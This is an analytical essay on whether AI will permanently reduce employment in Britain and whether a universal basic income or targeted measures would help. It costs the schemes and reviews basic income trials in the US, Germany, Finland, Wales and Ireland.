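Niemietz's best evidence is that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries and most people still have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute that record to "the generality of human capability". Each machine could do only a few things, so people could learn to do other work. The record is reassuring only if there is still other work for people to do. If AI can do most of what people can do, there may not be enough, and more examples of machines with narrower abilities wouldn't show otherwise.

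Horses are a useful comparison. The railways took over long-distance haulage, but goods still had to reach the station, and Britain kept needing more horses. Then lorries and tractors did that work too, and the number of working horses collapsed. Somebody who had studied only the railway age would have predicted a secure future for horses. Unlike horses, people own things, vote and choose what to buy, and they may go on preferring a human nurse or waiter. But those differences don't guarantee that there will be enough demand for human labour at a wage people can live on.

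None of this shows that AI will do most work. A program that can handle every office task still can't fit a boiler without a capable robot, and the robot would have to cost less than a plumber to replace one. People have also wrongly predicted the end of work before. That is a good reason to demand evidence from those who say this time is different, but it can't show that they are wrong.

Current data can't show whether AI will permanently reduce the number of jobs. Employers have had generative AI for about four years, and job losses are permanent only if they persist after workers have had time to find other jobs. Steady employment today doesn't disprove Amodei's argument, which concerns machines that can do nearly everything, because offices do not yet use such machines. The relevant evidence is how employment and pay change as firms use AI for more of their work.

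| What to watch | If jobs move | If demand for labour falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults in work | Dips, then recovers | Fails to recover even when the economy is growing |
| People who lose their jobs | Most find other work, some of it worse paid | Searches get longer, and retraining helps less and less |
| Young people in exposed occupations | They find work elsewhere, and the gap stops widening | The gap spreads to older workers and other occupations |
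| Typical pay after inflation | Eventually rises with output | Stagnates or falls while output grows |
| Expanding industries | Take on staff as sales grow | Sell more without taking on staff |

The British figures for 2026 look more like the middle column than the right-hand one, since the employment rate has risen a little, though pay after inflation was only 0.4% higher than a year earlier. The American gap among young workers is still widening but has not spread to older workers. Expanding industries would probably give the earliest warning of a lasting change, because they can be observed without waiting for a recession and a recovery. If people spent their savings from cheaper bookkeeping on eating out, and restaurants across the country doubled their sales without hiring more cooks or waiters, Niemietz's explanation of where the jobs go would be wrong.

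## What a basic income would cost, and whether targeted help would do better

The government would have to pay for a UBI whichever forecast about jobs proved right. After Stockwood's interview, O'Donnell quoted a cost of over £200bn a year for GB News in January, and Nicholson repeated the figure in City AM seven months later. It comes from *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025), an article that the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, wrote for a magazine aimed at A-level students.

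### Where the £200bn comes from

Britain has about 43 million people of working age, and the basic rate of Universal Credit was around £400 a month, or £4,800 a year. Paying that to all of them would cost £206bn a year, more than the whole NHS budget. The rate has since changed a little. *Universal Credit fails both as a safety net and as a gateway* (Spear, 2026) gives it as £4,063 to £5,098 a year, depending on the claimant's age. Paying everyone the higher amount would cost £219bn.

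Nicholson changed the estimate in two ways. She applied it to every adult, but including the more than 12 million pensioners would add about £60bn to the cost. She also wrote that scrapping "the entire benefit system" would not cover the cost, whereas the institute had referred only to means-tested benefits. The entire system includes the state pension, and O'Leary put the total benefits bill at around £350bn. Abolishing the whole system would easily pay for the UBI, though pensioners who received £4,800 a year instead of their state pension would be much poorer.

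The government has far less than £206bn to spare. The UK government's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in October, "rejects broad-based tax rises" and leaves a margin of £15bn in 2029-30 against the main limit on borrowing. The UBI's gross cost is nearly fourteen times that margin.

Bourne's £1 trillion estimate is for a payment of £19,200 a year, four times the payment behind the institute's £206bn figure, and it includes pensioners. Four times £206bn is about £825bn, so the larger payment explains nearly four-fifths of the gap between the two estimates. The remaining £175bn or so comes from covering more people. At £19,200 each, £1 trillion would pay about 52 million people, nine million more than the institute's figure covers. The Centre for Social Justice also costed a larger payment, £16,320 for each working-age adult, and put the total at about £670bn, as Tax Journal reported in about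 2018.

The cheaper payment is also much less use to someone who has lost her job. A bookkeeper who had earned £40,000 would receive 12% of her old salary. The Institute for Fiscal Studies notes that many supporters of UBI already consider the basic rate of Universal Credit too low for most people to live on.

### What the state would get back

All these figures are gross costs, the total the state pays out. The net cost subtracts the benefits the UBI replaces and the extra tax recipients pay back. Suppose the government pays every working-age adult £4,800 and funds it with an extra 20% tax on earnings. A care worker who earns £24,000 receives £4,800 and pays £4,800 more in tax. She adds £4,800 to the gross cost but is no better or worse off.

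A 20% tax would raise £206bn if earnings totalled £1.03 trillion, or £34,400 for each of the 30 million employees on British payrolls. Average pay is somewhat higher, so the example is realistic if people keep earning as much as they did before the tax.

Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, made a similar calculation with survey data on real households. Their UBI would pay £8,040 a year to each adult and £4,020 to each child, at a gross cost of £472bn. They assumed a 50% income tax rate for everyone who gained from the scheme. Subtracting the money people would in effect pay themselves reduced the cost to £139bn. They then subtracted the benefits a UBI could replace without making anyone in the poorest fifth worse off, which left £45bn, or about 2% of national income. The share of people in relative poverty would fall from 17.9% to 5%.

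This is the best evidence that a substantial UBI need not cost hundreds of billions of pounds in any sense that matters to the average household. But Widerquist and Arndt don't specify which taxes on better-off people would raise the £45bn. Some tenants who still received Housing Benefit would lose more than 85p of each extra pound over a small range of income. The model also holds behaviour fixed, so people earn the same at a 50% tax rate as they did before.

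Bourne's own net figures show how quickly the cost rises with the payment:

| Scheme | Payment per adult | Gross cost | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widerquist and Arndt | £8,040 | £472bn | £45bn |
| Bourne, at about the state pension rate | £10,400 | About £540bn | Just over £100bn |
| Bourne, at the rate in the English trial | £19,200 | About £1 trillion | £600bn |

The benefits and tax allowances that Bourne would abolish are worth roughly £400bn, whatever the size of the UBI. They cover most of the smaller payment but less than half of the larger one. His net figures look worse than Widerquist and Arndt's partly because his don't subtract the extra tax that recipients would pay.

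Bourne views UBI more favourably than his £1 trillion headline figure suggests. He wrote that he would find £100bn appealing if, in return, the government cut back minimum wages, employment protection and subsidies to struggling industries. He expected most voters to recoil, and he warned that families with several children or high rents could still lose money.

Small schemes can look almost free if the loss of the tax-free allowance is overlooked. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust published one for 2018-19 that would have paid working-age adults £65 a week and kept means-tested benefits. It would have raised income tax by 3p in the pound and abolished the allowance, which then let people earn £11,850 tax-free. Someone on £24,000 would have received £3,380 a year and paid £3,090 more in income tax, a gain of £290. Only £720 of the extra tax would have come from the 3p rise, and the rest from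 losing the allowance. Compass, a pressure group, later backed a similar design that would have cut the allowance from £12,570 to £750, according to the Big Issue.

Net cost also leaves out how higher tax rates reduce the reward for extra work. The care worker breaks even, but she keeps 20p less of the next pound she earns. Someone who pays tax and claims Universal Credit now keeps about 32p of an extra pound, because income tax and National Insurance take 28p and her benefit falls by 55% of what is left. (Spear says 31p, which was correct when Bourne was writing in 2023, before the government cut National Insurance.) If the UBI replaced her benefit, she would keep 52p. A colleague who doesn't claim would keep 52p instead of 72p. Far more people are in the colleague's position, so a UBI would improve the incentive to earn more for a minority and weaken it for most employees.

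### Paying billionaires

Niemietz objected to sending benefits to the Duke of Westminster and compared it to giving every police force the same budget. Bourne likewise objected to paying Premier League footballers and hedge fund managers. Both objections seem to support a negative income tax, which pays only people below an income threshold.

Suppose the maximum payment is £4,800 and the state withdraws 20p of it for every pound earned, so it runs out at £24,000. People pay an extra 20% tax on anything they earn above that level. The table compares this with a £4,800 UBI and a 20% tax on all earnings.

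| Earnings | With a UBI | With a negative income tax | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Receives £4,800, pays nothing | Receives £4,800 | +£4,800 |
| £12,000 | Receives £4,800, pays £2,400 | Receives £2,400 | +£2,400 |
| £24,000 | Receives £4,800, pays £4,800 | Receives and pays nothing | None |
| £48,000 | Receives £4,800, pays £9,600 | Pays £4,800 | −£4,800 |
| £1m | Receives £4,800, pays £200,000 | Pays £195,200 | −£195,200 |

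A person's final income is the same under both schemes. Each changes it by £4,800 minus a fifth of the person's earnings. A footballer on £1m loses £195,200 either way, so it makes no difference to him or to the Treasury whether the state first sends him £4,800.

The two schemes have different gross costs. For three people in the table, who earn nothing, £24,000 and £48,000, the UBI pays out and collects a total of £14,400, while the negative income tax pays out and collects £4,800. The UBI's gross cost is three times as high, though each person ends up with the same money under either scheme. With the same payment and the same rates, the negative income tax is therefore not "more affordable", as Bourne calls it. It would save money if officials assessed households instead of individuals, as he expects they would have to, because a banker's husband with no earnings of his own would then get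 nothing.

The objection about billionaires is therefore really about the tax that accompanies the payment. A tax on earnings would recover the payment from a highly paid footballer. But under either scheme, a duke who had no salary and lived mainly on income from property would receive £4,800 and pay no extra tax. To recover the money from him, the government would have to tax rents, dividends and capital gains as well.

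A UBI is paid every month regardless of earnings, whereas a negative income tax can be calculated only once the government knows what the recipient has earned. A bookkeeper who loses her job in March could therefore wait longer for help under the latter. British employers already report pay to the tax authority each payday, and Universal Credit uses those reports, so the delay need not be long for employees. A delay would be harder to avoid for self-employed people, who usually report their income once a year.

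### Paying only displaced workers

The interview is ambiguous, and Stockwood may have meant a payment only for people who lose their jobs to AI. Paying £4,800 a year to 500,000 displaced workers would cost £2.4bn, about 1% of the cost of paying every working-age adult. The state could afford to pay each of them more. Paying £20,000, half the bookkeeper's old salary, would cost £10bn, minus any Universal Credit they would otherwise have claimed.

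It would be hard to prove that AI caused the job loss. The worker would want to say that it did, and her employer would have no reason to disagree and could make the redundancy easier by agreeing. But if the government funded the scheme by charging firms that replace staff with AI, the employer would have a reason to blame poor sales instead.

The United States tried something similar for decades with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and income support to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports had contributed to the layoffs. Job losses from AI may be harder to trace. Imports are recorded at customs, but a firm that uses AI to do more work and then decides not to replace a retiring worker may never have identified a job that AI took.

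A simpler solution is to pay everyone who is unemployed, whether or not AI was the cause. At the current unemployment rate of 4.6%, about 1.6 million people are looking for work, and paying each of them an extra £4,800 would cost £7.7bn. This would cover graduates who had never been hired and people who had lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Supporters of UBI are right that a universal payment avoids arguments about who deserves help, but it would cost £204bn more than the narrow scheme. Paying everyone who is unemployed would cost £5.3bn more than the narrow scheme and would still avoid the argument about AI.

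### What a windfall levy could raise

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the levy on technology companies that Stockwood suggested. The nearest existing tax is the digital services tax, which Parliament introduced in 2020 and which takes 2% of large online platforms' revenue from British users. It raised £944m in 2025-26, up from £808m the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026).

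Shared among 43 million people, £944m is £22 each for the year. A 2% tax that raises this amount implies taxable revenue of about £47bn, and even taking all of that revenue would not fund a quarter of a £4,800 UBI. But an extra tax of about 5% on the same revenue would raise £2.4bn for the narrow payment to displaced workers, if the companies did not change their behaviour.

A levy on profits would probably be harder to collect, because companies can move profits more easily than customers. Suppose an AI company sells £1bn of services in Britain and spends £300m on providing them. Its profit is £700m, and a 38% levy would raise £266m. But if the British subsidiary pays its parent company a £650m licence fee for the software, it reports a profit of only £50m, and the levy raises £19m. Tax authorities can challenge the fee, but they have no open-market price for such a licence to compare it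 with.

Taxing AI when people use it would avoid some of this. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, charged at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and companies often charge by the token.) The tax would apply even if the seller was in California, as long as the customer was in Britain.

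In *Taxing times*, a paper for the centre-left Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), Oxford professor Ben Ansell considers the same tax and sees two problems if Britain acts alone. British firms would pay more for AI than their foreign competitors, and the government would have to ask American and Chinese companies to submit to continuous auditing "for British fiscal needs" (quoted in The National, 2026). He thinks the tax would probably require international cooperation. IPPR's summary of the paper estimates that a tax on gamblers' winnings would raise £1bn to £3bn, but gives no figure for the AI taxes.

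The National reports that the institute is close to Burnham's leadership team, so another of Ansell's suggestions may matter despite its brief mention. He would consider taxing people on what they spend, at higher rates for big spenders, and compensating others with a tax-free allowance, a negative income tax or a UBI. Unlike a tax on earnings, a tax on spending would reach a duke who lives on rents.

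Britain may find it hard to keep even its existing digital services tax. Tax Justice UK quoted Mike Lewis, director of the research group TaxWatch, asking whether promised technology investment was worth giving up one of the country's few defences against tax avoidance. TaxWatch's *Has the Chancellor agreed a $6 billion tax break* puts the cost of abolishing the tax at £2.8bn to £3.5bn between 2026 and 2029.

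The windfall tax on oil and gas shows how unreliable such revenue can be. In November 2022 the government expected it to raise up to £41.6bn. By the following March the forecast was £26bn because energy prices had fallen, City AM's *Windfall tax revenue set to slump 40 per cent* reported. In *Energy*, a written answer to an MP, Treasury minister Murray (2025) said the tax had raised more than £10bn since 2022 and should raise another £10.8bn by 2030. The total of roughly £21bn is about half the original estimate. Yet the government has since raised the rate from 35% to 38% and extended the tax by two years, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility, its independent forecaster.

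Oil should be easier to tax than AI because a North Sea oilfield can't be moved to Ireland. Domestic banks are also fairly immobile. Even so, the campaign group Positive Money estimates that a 38% levy on the profits of large British banks would raise £18.9bn in 2026, according to FStech's *Windfall tax on UK banks 'could raise £19bn' say campaigners* (2026). That is 9% of the cost of the £4,800 UBI, even though the banks were on course for unusually good profits.

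A government that could not rely on a levy would have to use ordinary taxes. Income tax and National Insurance provide almost half of its revenue, according to Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, so it would be exposed to the shortfall Jones warned about. If total earnings fell by a quarter, the 20% tax in the earlier example would raise £155bn instead of £206bn.

### Whether landlords would get the money

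Nicholson also argues that a UBI would push up prices and so worsen inequality, because people would spend the extra cash on housing, health and care, where supply cannot keep up. AI can make software and office work very cheap, but it cannot quickly produce more land, houses or doctors.

A basic income can push up rents where housing is scarce. Suppose a town has 100 flats and 110 households who want one. If every household receives an extra £100 a month and nobody builds another flat, ten households still miss out, and the others may bid up rents by most of the £100, passing that money to landlords.

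But a UBI funded by taxes doesn't give every household an extra £100. With the 20% tax, a single person on £24,000 would have no more to spend than before, and one on £48,000 would have £400 a month less. Rents would probably rise for the cheapest flats and fall for better ones. Critics are right that poor tenants would lose part of their gain to landlords, but those tenants could also outbid some people who used to have more money than they did. Overall, inequality would be unlikely to get worse.

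Nicholson's argument is even weaker in the situation that worried Stockwood. A bookkeeper who loses a £40,000 salary and gains £4,800 from a UBI will not bid up rents. People who keep their jobs may use the money they save from cheaper software to buy bigger houses. That would raise house prices with or without a UBI, and the bookkeeper would be even less able to afford them without the payment.

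The argument is stronger if the government borrows the money or raises it from foreign shareholders who would not otherwise have spent it in Britain. Total spending would then increase, and some of the extra money would go on a fixed number of homes. The levy that Stockwood suggested would therefore be more likely to push up rents than an ordinary tax on British earnings, if it brought in much money. Health care is a poor example in either case, because the NHS provides most treatment free and patients with more cash cannot bid for it.

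### What else the money could buy

Targeted help usually reduces poverty more per pound than a UBI does. In a Scottish study by the Fraser of Allander Institute, reported by the Economics Observatory, a UBI cost £293,000 a year for each child it lifted out of poverty, compared with £10,000 for policies aimed at the poorest families. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UBI, because it divides the cost of paying everyone by the number of children lifted out of poverty. It is also of limited relevance to bookkeepers, who may not be poor when they lose their jobs. Even so, the thirtyfold difference is too large for these limitations to explain entirely.

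The main alternatives cover different people. Some of the costs below are illustrations rather than official estimates.

| Measure | Who is covered | Cost | Incentive to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler Universal Credit | Families with low incomes and limited savings | About £1.6bn a year to let working claimants keep 5p more per pound | Better for most claimants |
| Hiring subsidies | People whom employers take on under the scheme | £820m over three years for the current youth scheme | Strong, since the money depends on a job |
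| Retraining | People who take a course | £2.5bn for 500,000 courses at £5,000 each | Indirect, through better pay later |
| Milburn's Youth Allowance | Young people who pass a means test and accept obligations | Part of a package costing billions | Good until the payment starts to shrink |
| Byrne's AI dividend fund | The public | £100bn of assets to pay each working-age adult £93 a year | Almost no effect at that size |
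| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Every citizen | The same for a fund of the same size | Almost no effect at that size |

Niemietz preferred to build on Universal Credit, which the government was reviewing in March. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Universal credit review* (2026) puts the number of families receiving it at 6.3 million and identifies a fault that ministers could correct without a new system. Councils run a separate scheme to help with council tax, and this help also shrinks as Universal Credit claimants earn more. Someone who earns another £1 loses 55p of Universal Credit. If her council then withdraws 20% of the remaining 45p, she loses another 9p, or 64p in total. Some claimants lose more than the extra £1 they earn, so they would be better off refusing the work.

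Cutting the withdrawal rate from 55% to 50% would give an extra £500 a year to a claimant who earns £10,000 above the level at which withdrawal starts. If all 3.1 million working claimants earned that much, the cut would cost £1.6bn a year, plus the cost of people who newly qualified. That is good value as an incentive, though it would not help people the means test excludes.

Spear would go further and replace both Universal Credit and the tax-free allowance with a payment to every citizen. He suggests starting at £2,514 a year, which is what the allowance is worth to a basic-rate taxpayer. Most workers would swap the allowance for a payment of the same value, so the scheme would be cheap. But an unemployed claimant on £5,098 a year would lose more than half her income unless another benefit made up the difference.

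**Hiring subsidies** come closest to what the Financial Times columnist wanted, because they pay for jobs rather than replacing them. The government's Jobs Guarantee offers six-month paid placements to people aged 18 to 21 who have been on Universal Credit and looking for work for at least 18 months, according to techUK, a trade association. The weakness of such schemes is that employers collect money for people they would have hired anyway. If the state pays £3,000 for each of 100 recruits, and 60 would have been hired without the subsidy, it spends £7,500 for each extra job.

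In April, IPPR made a related proposal to change taxes and subsidies so that they reward firms for making workers more productive rather than for automating their roles. This would help people before they lost their jobs. But it is hard to separate raising productivity from automating roles, since software that doubles a bookkeeper's output may also allow her firm to employ half as many bookkeepers.

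**Retraining.** Stockwood wanted retraining as well as some form of basic income, which makes sense because people need money to live on while they learn a new trade. Giving 500,000 people £4,800 and a £5,000 course each would cost £4.9bn. Tax Journal's article preferred lifelong training to a UBI and praised the Danish approach, in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily but those dismissed get generous benefits and compulsory training. Both depend on jobs being available after training, which Amodei's argument puts in doubt.

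Alan Milburn's proposed Youth Allowance would suit graduates who cannot find work, because they would not need to have lost a job to qualify. He also proposes an AI Youth Observatory and wants to reduce the share of young people not in work, education or training to 5%. Lee argues that if the observatory finds that entry-level jobs are disappearing, it would be wrong to make young people's survival depend on taking part in government-defined activities. He suggests starting a UBI with the young instead.

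That would cost more, but not prohibitively more. Luke Martinelli estimated, in work published by the University of Bath, that paying everyone aged 18 to 25 and replacing three of their existing benefits would cost £23bn and reduce poverty by around 10%. The estimate is several years old, and the cost would be higher now. Much of the money would go to young people who already had jobs or whose parents supported them. But nobody would lose the payment by finding work, and graduates would not have to prove that they were poor or looking hard enough for work.

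Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund would raise money but would not itself protect people who lose their jobs. The fund would be permanent and would take a share of company profits that public money, infrastructure or data helped to create. In one of his examples, a government could ask for a stake in return for connecting a data centre to the grid sooner. Firms such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

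This avoids one of the main problems with a windfall levy, since a company can move its profits abroad but not a data centre near Scunthorpe. Byrne wants to persuade the public to accept AI. He cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of people expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. He wants British firms to adopt AI faster, and some people may lose their jobs as a result before the fund has paid them anything.

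Funds take a long time to grow. If a fund pays out 4% of its value each year, £100bn would provide £93 a year for each working-age adult. Paying each of them £4,800 a year would require more than £5 trillion, well above what the British economy produces in a year. Alaska has used oil revenues to pay its residents a universal dividend for decades, but the dividend is generally only around $1,500 a year, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, even though the state has a small population and a great deal of oil.

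The same arithmetic applies to the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April. That month Altman, who had once put $14m into testing a basic income, said he "no longer believe[d] in UBI as much", which Nicholson welcomed. But Altman's May interview with The Atlantic, which Knight summarises, suggests that he doubts fixed cash payments rather than the idea of paying everybody. A fund that sent every citizen a dividend would also pay rich people such as the Duke of Westminster, without requiring anyone to look for work.

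## Whether unconditional payments change how people work

Critics of UBI often treat three predictions as one. Whyte expects people to work less, Niemietz expects them to choose work that few others will pay for, and Bird and Bryson fear they will become dependent on the state. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a novelist with few paying readers may write for sixty hours a week, and a care worker who gives up her Friday shift may still support herself.

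Each prediction needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether people work less by paying a randomly chosen group and comparing its hours and employment with those of a similar group. If Niemietz is right, people will move into occupations where they earn little, even if their hours stay the same. Dependence is harder to measure, but if payments make people less able to support themselves, they should claim more of other benefits, search less for work, or struggle to find jobs when the payments stop. No trial can test Bryson's fear that a government might abandon people who have nothing to withhold from it.

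### Hours and jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois by the research group OpenResearch. The trial grew out of Sam Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year, which the larger payment raised by roughly 40%.

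Employment was 4.1 percentage points lower among people who received the larger payment, and they worked 1.3 hours a week less, a fall of about 4%. Their partners reduced their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar of the payment, households earned about 28 cents less. The employment figure combines survey data with payroll records. The fall was 2.3 points in the surveys alone and 6.6 points in the payroll records alone. Payroll records miss some contract and gig work, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

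Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, job hunting or self-improvement. Recipients who worked did not have better jobs, although supporters of UBI often hope that payments will let people wait for more suitable work. Economists who forecast the results were roughly right about the fall in work but too optimistic about wages and study. Recipients could have kept working and spent more, but some preferred the time off.

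The German trial appears to contradict the American one. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 similar people who did not. A charity funded by small donations provided the money. All participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and more than nine in ten were working at the start. Employment among recipients fell by 0.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, too little to distinguish from no change.

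But with only 107 recipients, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about five, which includes the American result. The German recipients also worked an estimated 1.3 hours less a week, although that could be due to chance. The studies differ mainly in how people worked less. The American reduction came mostly from people who had no job, whereas about 3% of the German recipients moved from full-time to part-time work.

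Finland's experiment tested whether unemployed people would take more jobs if work paid better and they were no longer required to look for it. In 2017 and 2018, 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 received €560 a month, according to *Basic income experiment* (2020) by Kela, the national benefits agency. The payment replaced a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size, but recipients could keep it when they found work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) report in *Removing welfare traps* that this cut the share of a full-time wage lost to tax and reduced benefits by 23 percentage points. On a wage of €2,000 a month, that would be worth €460.

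In the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients worked no more days than people on the ordinary benefit. They worked somewhat more in the second, according to EconPol's *Basic Income Has Small Effect on Employment in Finland*. VATT's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) notes that this small effect is hard to interpret because Finland had by then introduced a new system for getting unemployed people into work. Removing the duty to look for work did not make people give up on it, but a large financial incentive did not move many of them into jobs either.

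The British evidence is still incomplete. From 2022, Wales offered young people leaving care at 18 a payment of £1,600 a month (£1,280 after tax) for two years. Of those eligible, 644 (97%) accepted. The latest evaluation, the Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (2026), relies on interviews and focus groups. Some recipients paid for courses or took time to decide what they wanted to do, while others felt less urgency about finding a job. One head of service described young people who had been doing well, "sometimes even working", and then stopped. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how common this was or how many would have stopped anyway. The evaluators expect to publish measured outcomes in 2027.

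| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison | Effect on employment | Effect on weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | Down 4.1 points | Down 1.3 |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people without the payment | No clear change | Down 1.3, possibly by chance |
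| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, replacing a benefit | People on the ordinary benefit | Little or no change | Study counted days in work instead |
| Wales, 2022–25 | 644 care leavers | £1,280 a month after tax for two years | None in the interviews | Due in 2027 | Due in 2027 |

### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the gap between the German and American results, but the participants' circumstances probably matter too. Only 58% of the Americans had a job when they enrolled. People who are out of work can respond to a payment by waiting longer before they accept a job, and the average spell without work lengthened from 7.8 months to 8.6. Nearly all the German recipients had a job, so they had to decide whether to give it up.

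Many of the Americans' jobs also offered little choice of hours. At the start, 44% of those in work said they would prefer more or fewer hours. A warehouse worker who can't get Fridays off may quit, whereas a German office worker may be able to go part-time.

The size of the payment is a poor explanation for the difference between the German and American results. It was worth between 46% and 110% of a German recipient's household income, compared with about 40% for the average American household, yet the Germans did not leave work in larger numbers. Finland's result is simpler to explain. The payment only replaced recipients' unemployment benefit, so they had no extra money to pay for time off while they remained unemployed.

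Education may also matter. In the American trial, people without a degree seem to have reduced their earnings more than graduates, whose wages, if anything, rose slightly. Vivalt and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory, because a study that compares many small groups will find some differences by chance. If the pattern is real, accountants might respond less to a UBI than warehouse staff.

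### How many people would become artists

Niemietz's prediction about crowded creative occupations could be right even if nobody worked fewer hours. Ireland has tested part of it. From 2022 it paid 2,000 artists and creative workers €325 a week, according to the UBI Lab Network's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot*. The pilot compared them with artists who did not receive the payment. After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the comparison group, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* reported that they spent 3.5 fewer hours on other work and had made 3.9 more pieces in the previous six months.

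As Niemietz would expect, the payment led people who wanted to make art to make more of it and do less of the work that had supported them. But their total work rose by about seven and a half hours a week, if they reported their time accurately.

The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* puts the return at €1.39 for every euro of public money, but that figure includes an estimated value for audiences' engagement with the arts as well as sales, so it doesn't show how much of the extra art people wanted to buy. According to the same analysis, taxes and welfare savings reduced the net cost from €105m to under €72m. The payment counted as income for both tax and benefits, so the state presumably recovered some of that money from the payment itself. Niemietz could accept all these figures and still object that taxpayers had chosen to support artists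 whom customers would not.

But every recipient of the Irish scheme was already an artist or creative worker, so it can't show how many care workers would become novelists if everyone received a payment. To find that out, researchers have to pay people in ordinary jobs and see what work they move into.

In Germany, recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to change employers. Self-employment, which is common among artists, rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and the share in training or education rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. In America, recipients became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but not significantly more of them started one. Their self-employment income and enrolment in higher education hardly changed. They were more likely to say that they would take a job only if it was interesting or meaningful,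 but that difference disappeared once Vivalt and colleagues allowed for the many questions they had asked.

None of this suggests a rush into the arts, but the trials could easily have missed a smaller shift. If a UBI turned one worker in 100 into a full-time artist, Britain would gain roughly 300,000 artists, enough to crowd most creative trades, but the German trial would have had only about one among its 107 recipients. Time diaries might also miss amateurs, because a care worker who spends her free afternoon writing a novel could reasonably record it as leisure.

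Three years is also a short time in which to change career. Bourne made this point about the planned English trial, and it is the best reason for Niemietz to doubt these results. The evidence gives little support to his prediction of "far more" novelists and musicians, but does not refute it. "Far more" could mean a few per cent of the workforce, which only a much larger and longer trial would reliably detect.

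### Whether recipients became dependent

On the narrow question of whether recipients claim more of other benefits, the trials provide little support for critics. German recipients claimed no more unemployment benefit than the comparison group. American recipients did not claim significantly more public support either, and the estimate was a slight decrease. Verho and colleagues found that Finnish recipients kept using job services at a high rate after these were no longer compulsory.

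The American evidence about job hunting is mixed. Recipients were more likely to have applied for work recently, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the comparison group, which averaged 5.5. The gap in employment widened during the trial, as critics might expect if people were losing the habit of work, but narrowed towards the end, when recipients were searching harder. Payroll records still showed a gap after the payments stopped, though it was smaller and could be due to chance. Most people who worked less seem to have been responding to the money rather than losing the ability to hold a job.

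Critics should pay more attention to the finding that recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do. Recipients may have used the money to see a doctor and get a diagnosis, or may have found illness an easier explanation for being out of work. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the final survey, which makes a lasting effect less likely.

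People can also depend on a payment because they have arranged their lives around it. American recipients saved almost none of the money. In Wales, some care leavers built up savings, but others spent theirs within months of the last payment or fell into debt. Those who moved to Universal Credit went from £1,280 a month to a basic rate that is now about £340 for a single person under 25, before any help with rent. They also had to accept conditions again.

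Yet the Welsh payment made many young people less dependent on officials while it lasted. Social workers said young people needed less formal support, and some welcomed talking to them about relationships and ambitions instead of bills. Others worried that vulnerable recipients were "disappearing" once they no longer needed help with money. A permanent UBI would avoid the sudden loss of income after two years, but vulnerable people might still stop asking for help.

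### What a job provides besides money

The Financial Times columnist thought a job had value beyond its pay. Testing this requires comparing people who receive money with people who receive a similar amount and a job. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues made this comparison in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, in a 2022 study that Economics for Inclusive Prosperity cites. They gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount of cash without work, and the workers' wellbeing improved more. But people in a camp have few other ways to fill the day, so work may matter more to them than to somebody in Grimsby.

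A job guarantee in Marienthal, Austria, provides evidence from a rich country. It ran from 2020 to 2024, according to Kasy (2025), an Oxford economist who helped evaluate both this scheme and the German basic income. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment there in the 1930s. Anyone who had been out of work for a long time could have a job after a short preparation period, and almost everyone who received an offer took it.

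Participants had more structure to their days, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others. They gained only about €153 a month on average, because they lost benefits when they started work. At 30 hours a week, that is little more than €1 an hour. Most of them must have wanted something other than the money, unless they feared losing benefits if they refused the work.

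The scheme seems to have helped people outside it too. Recently unemployed people in the town left unemployment faster than those in a statistical comparison group of similar towns, and total employment rose by more than the number of guaranteed jobs. Critics of job guarantees worry about the opposite, that people will stop looking for ordinary work while they wait to qualify, or that public jobs will replace private ones. The net cost to the state was about €220 a month for each participant.

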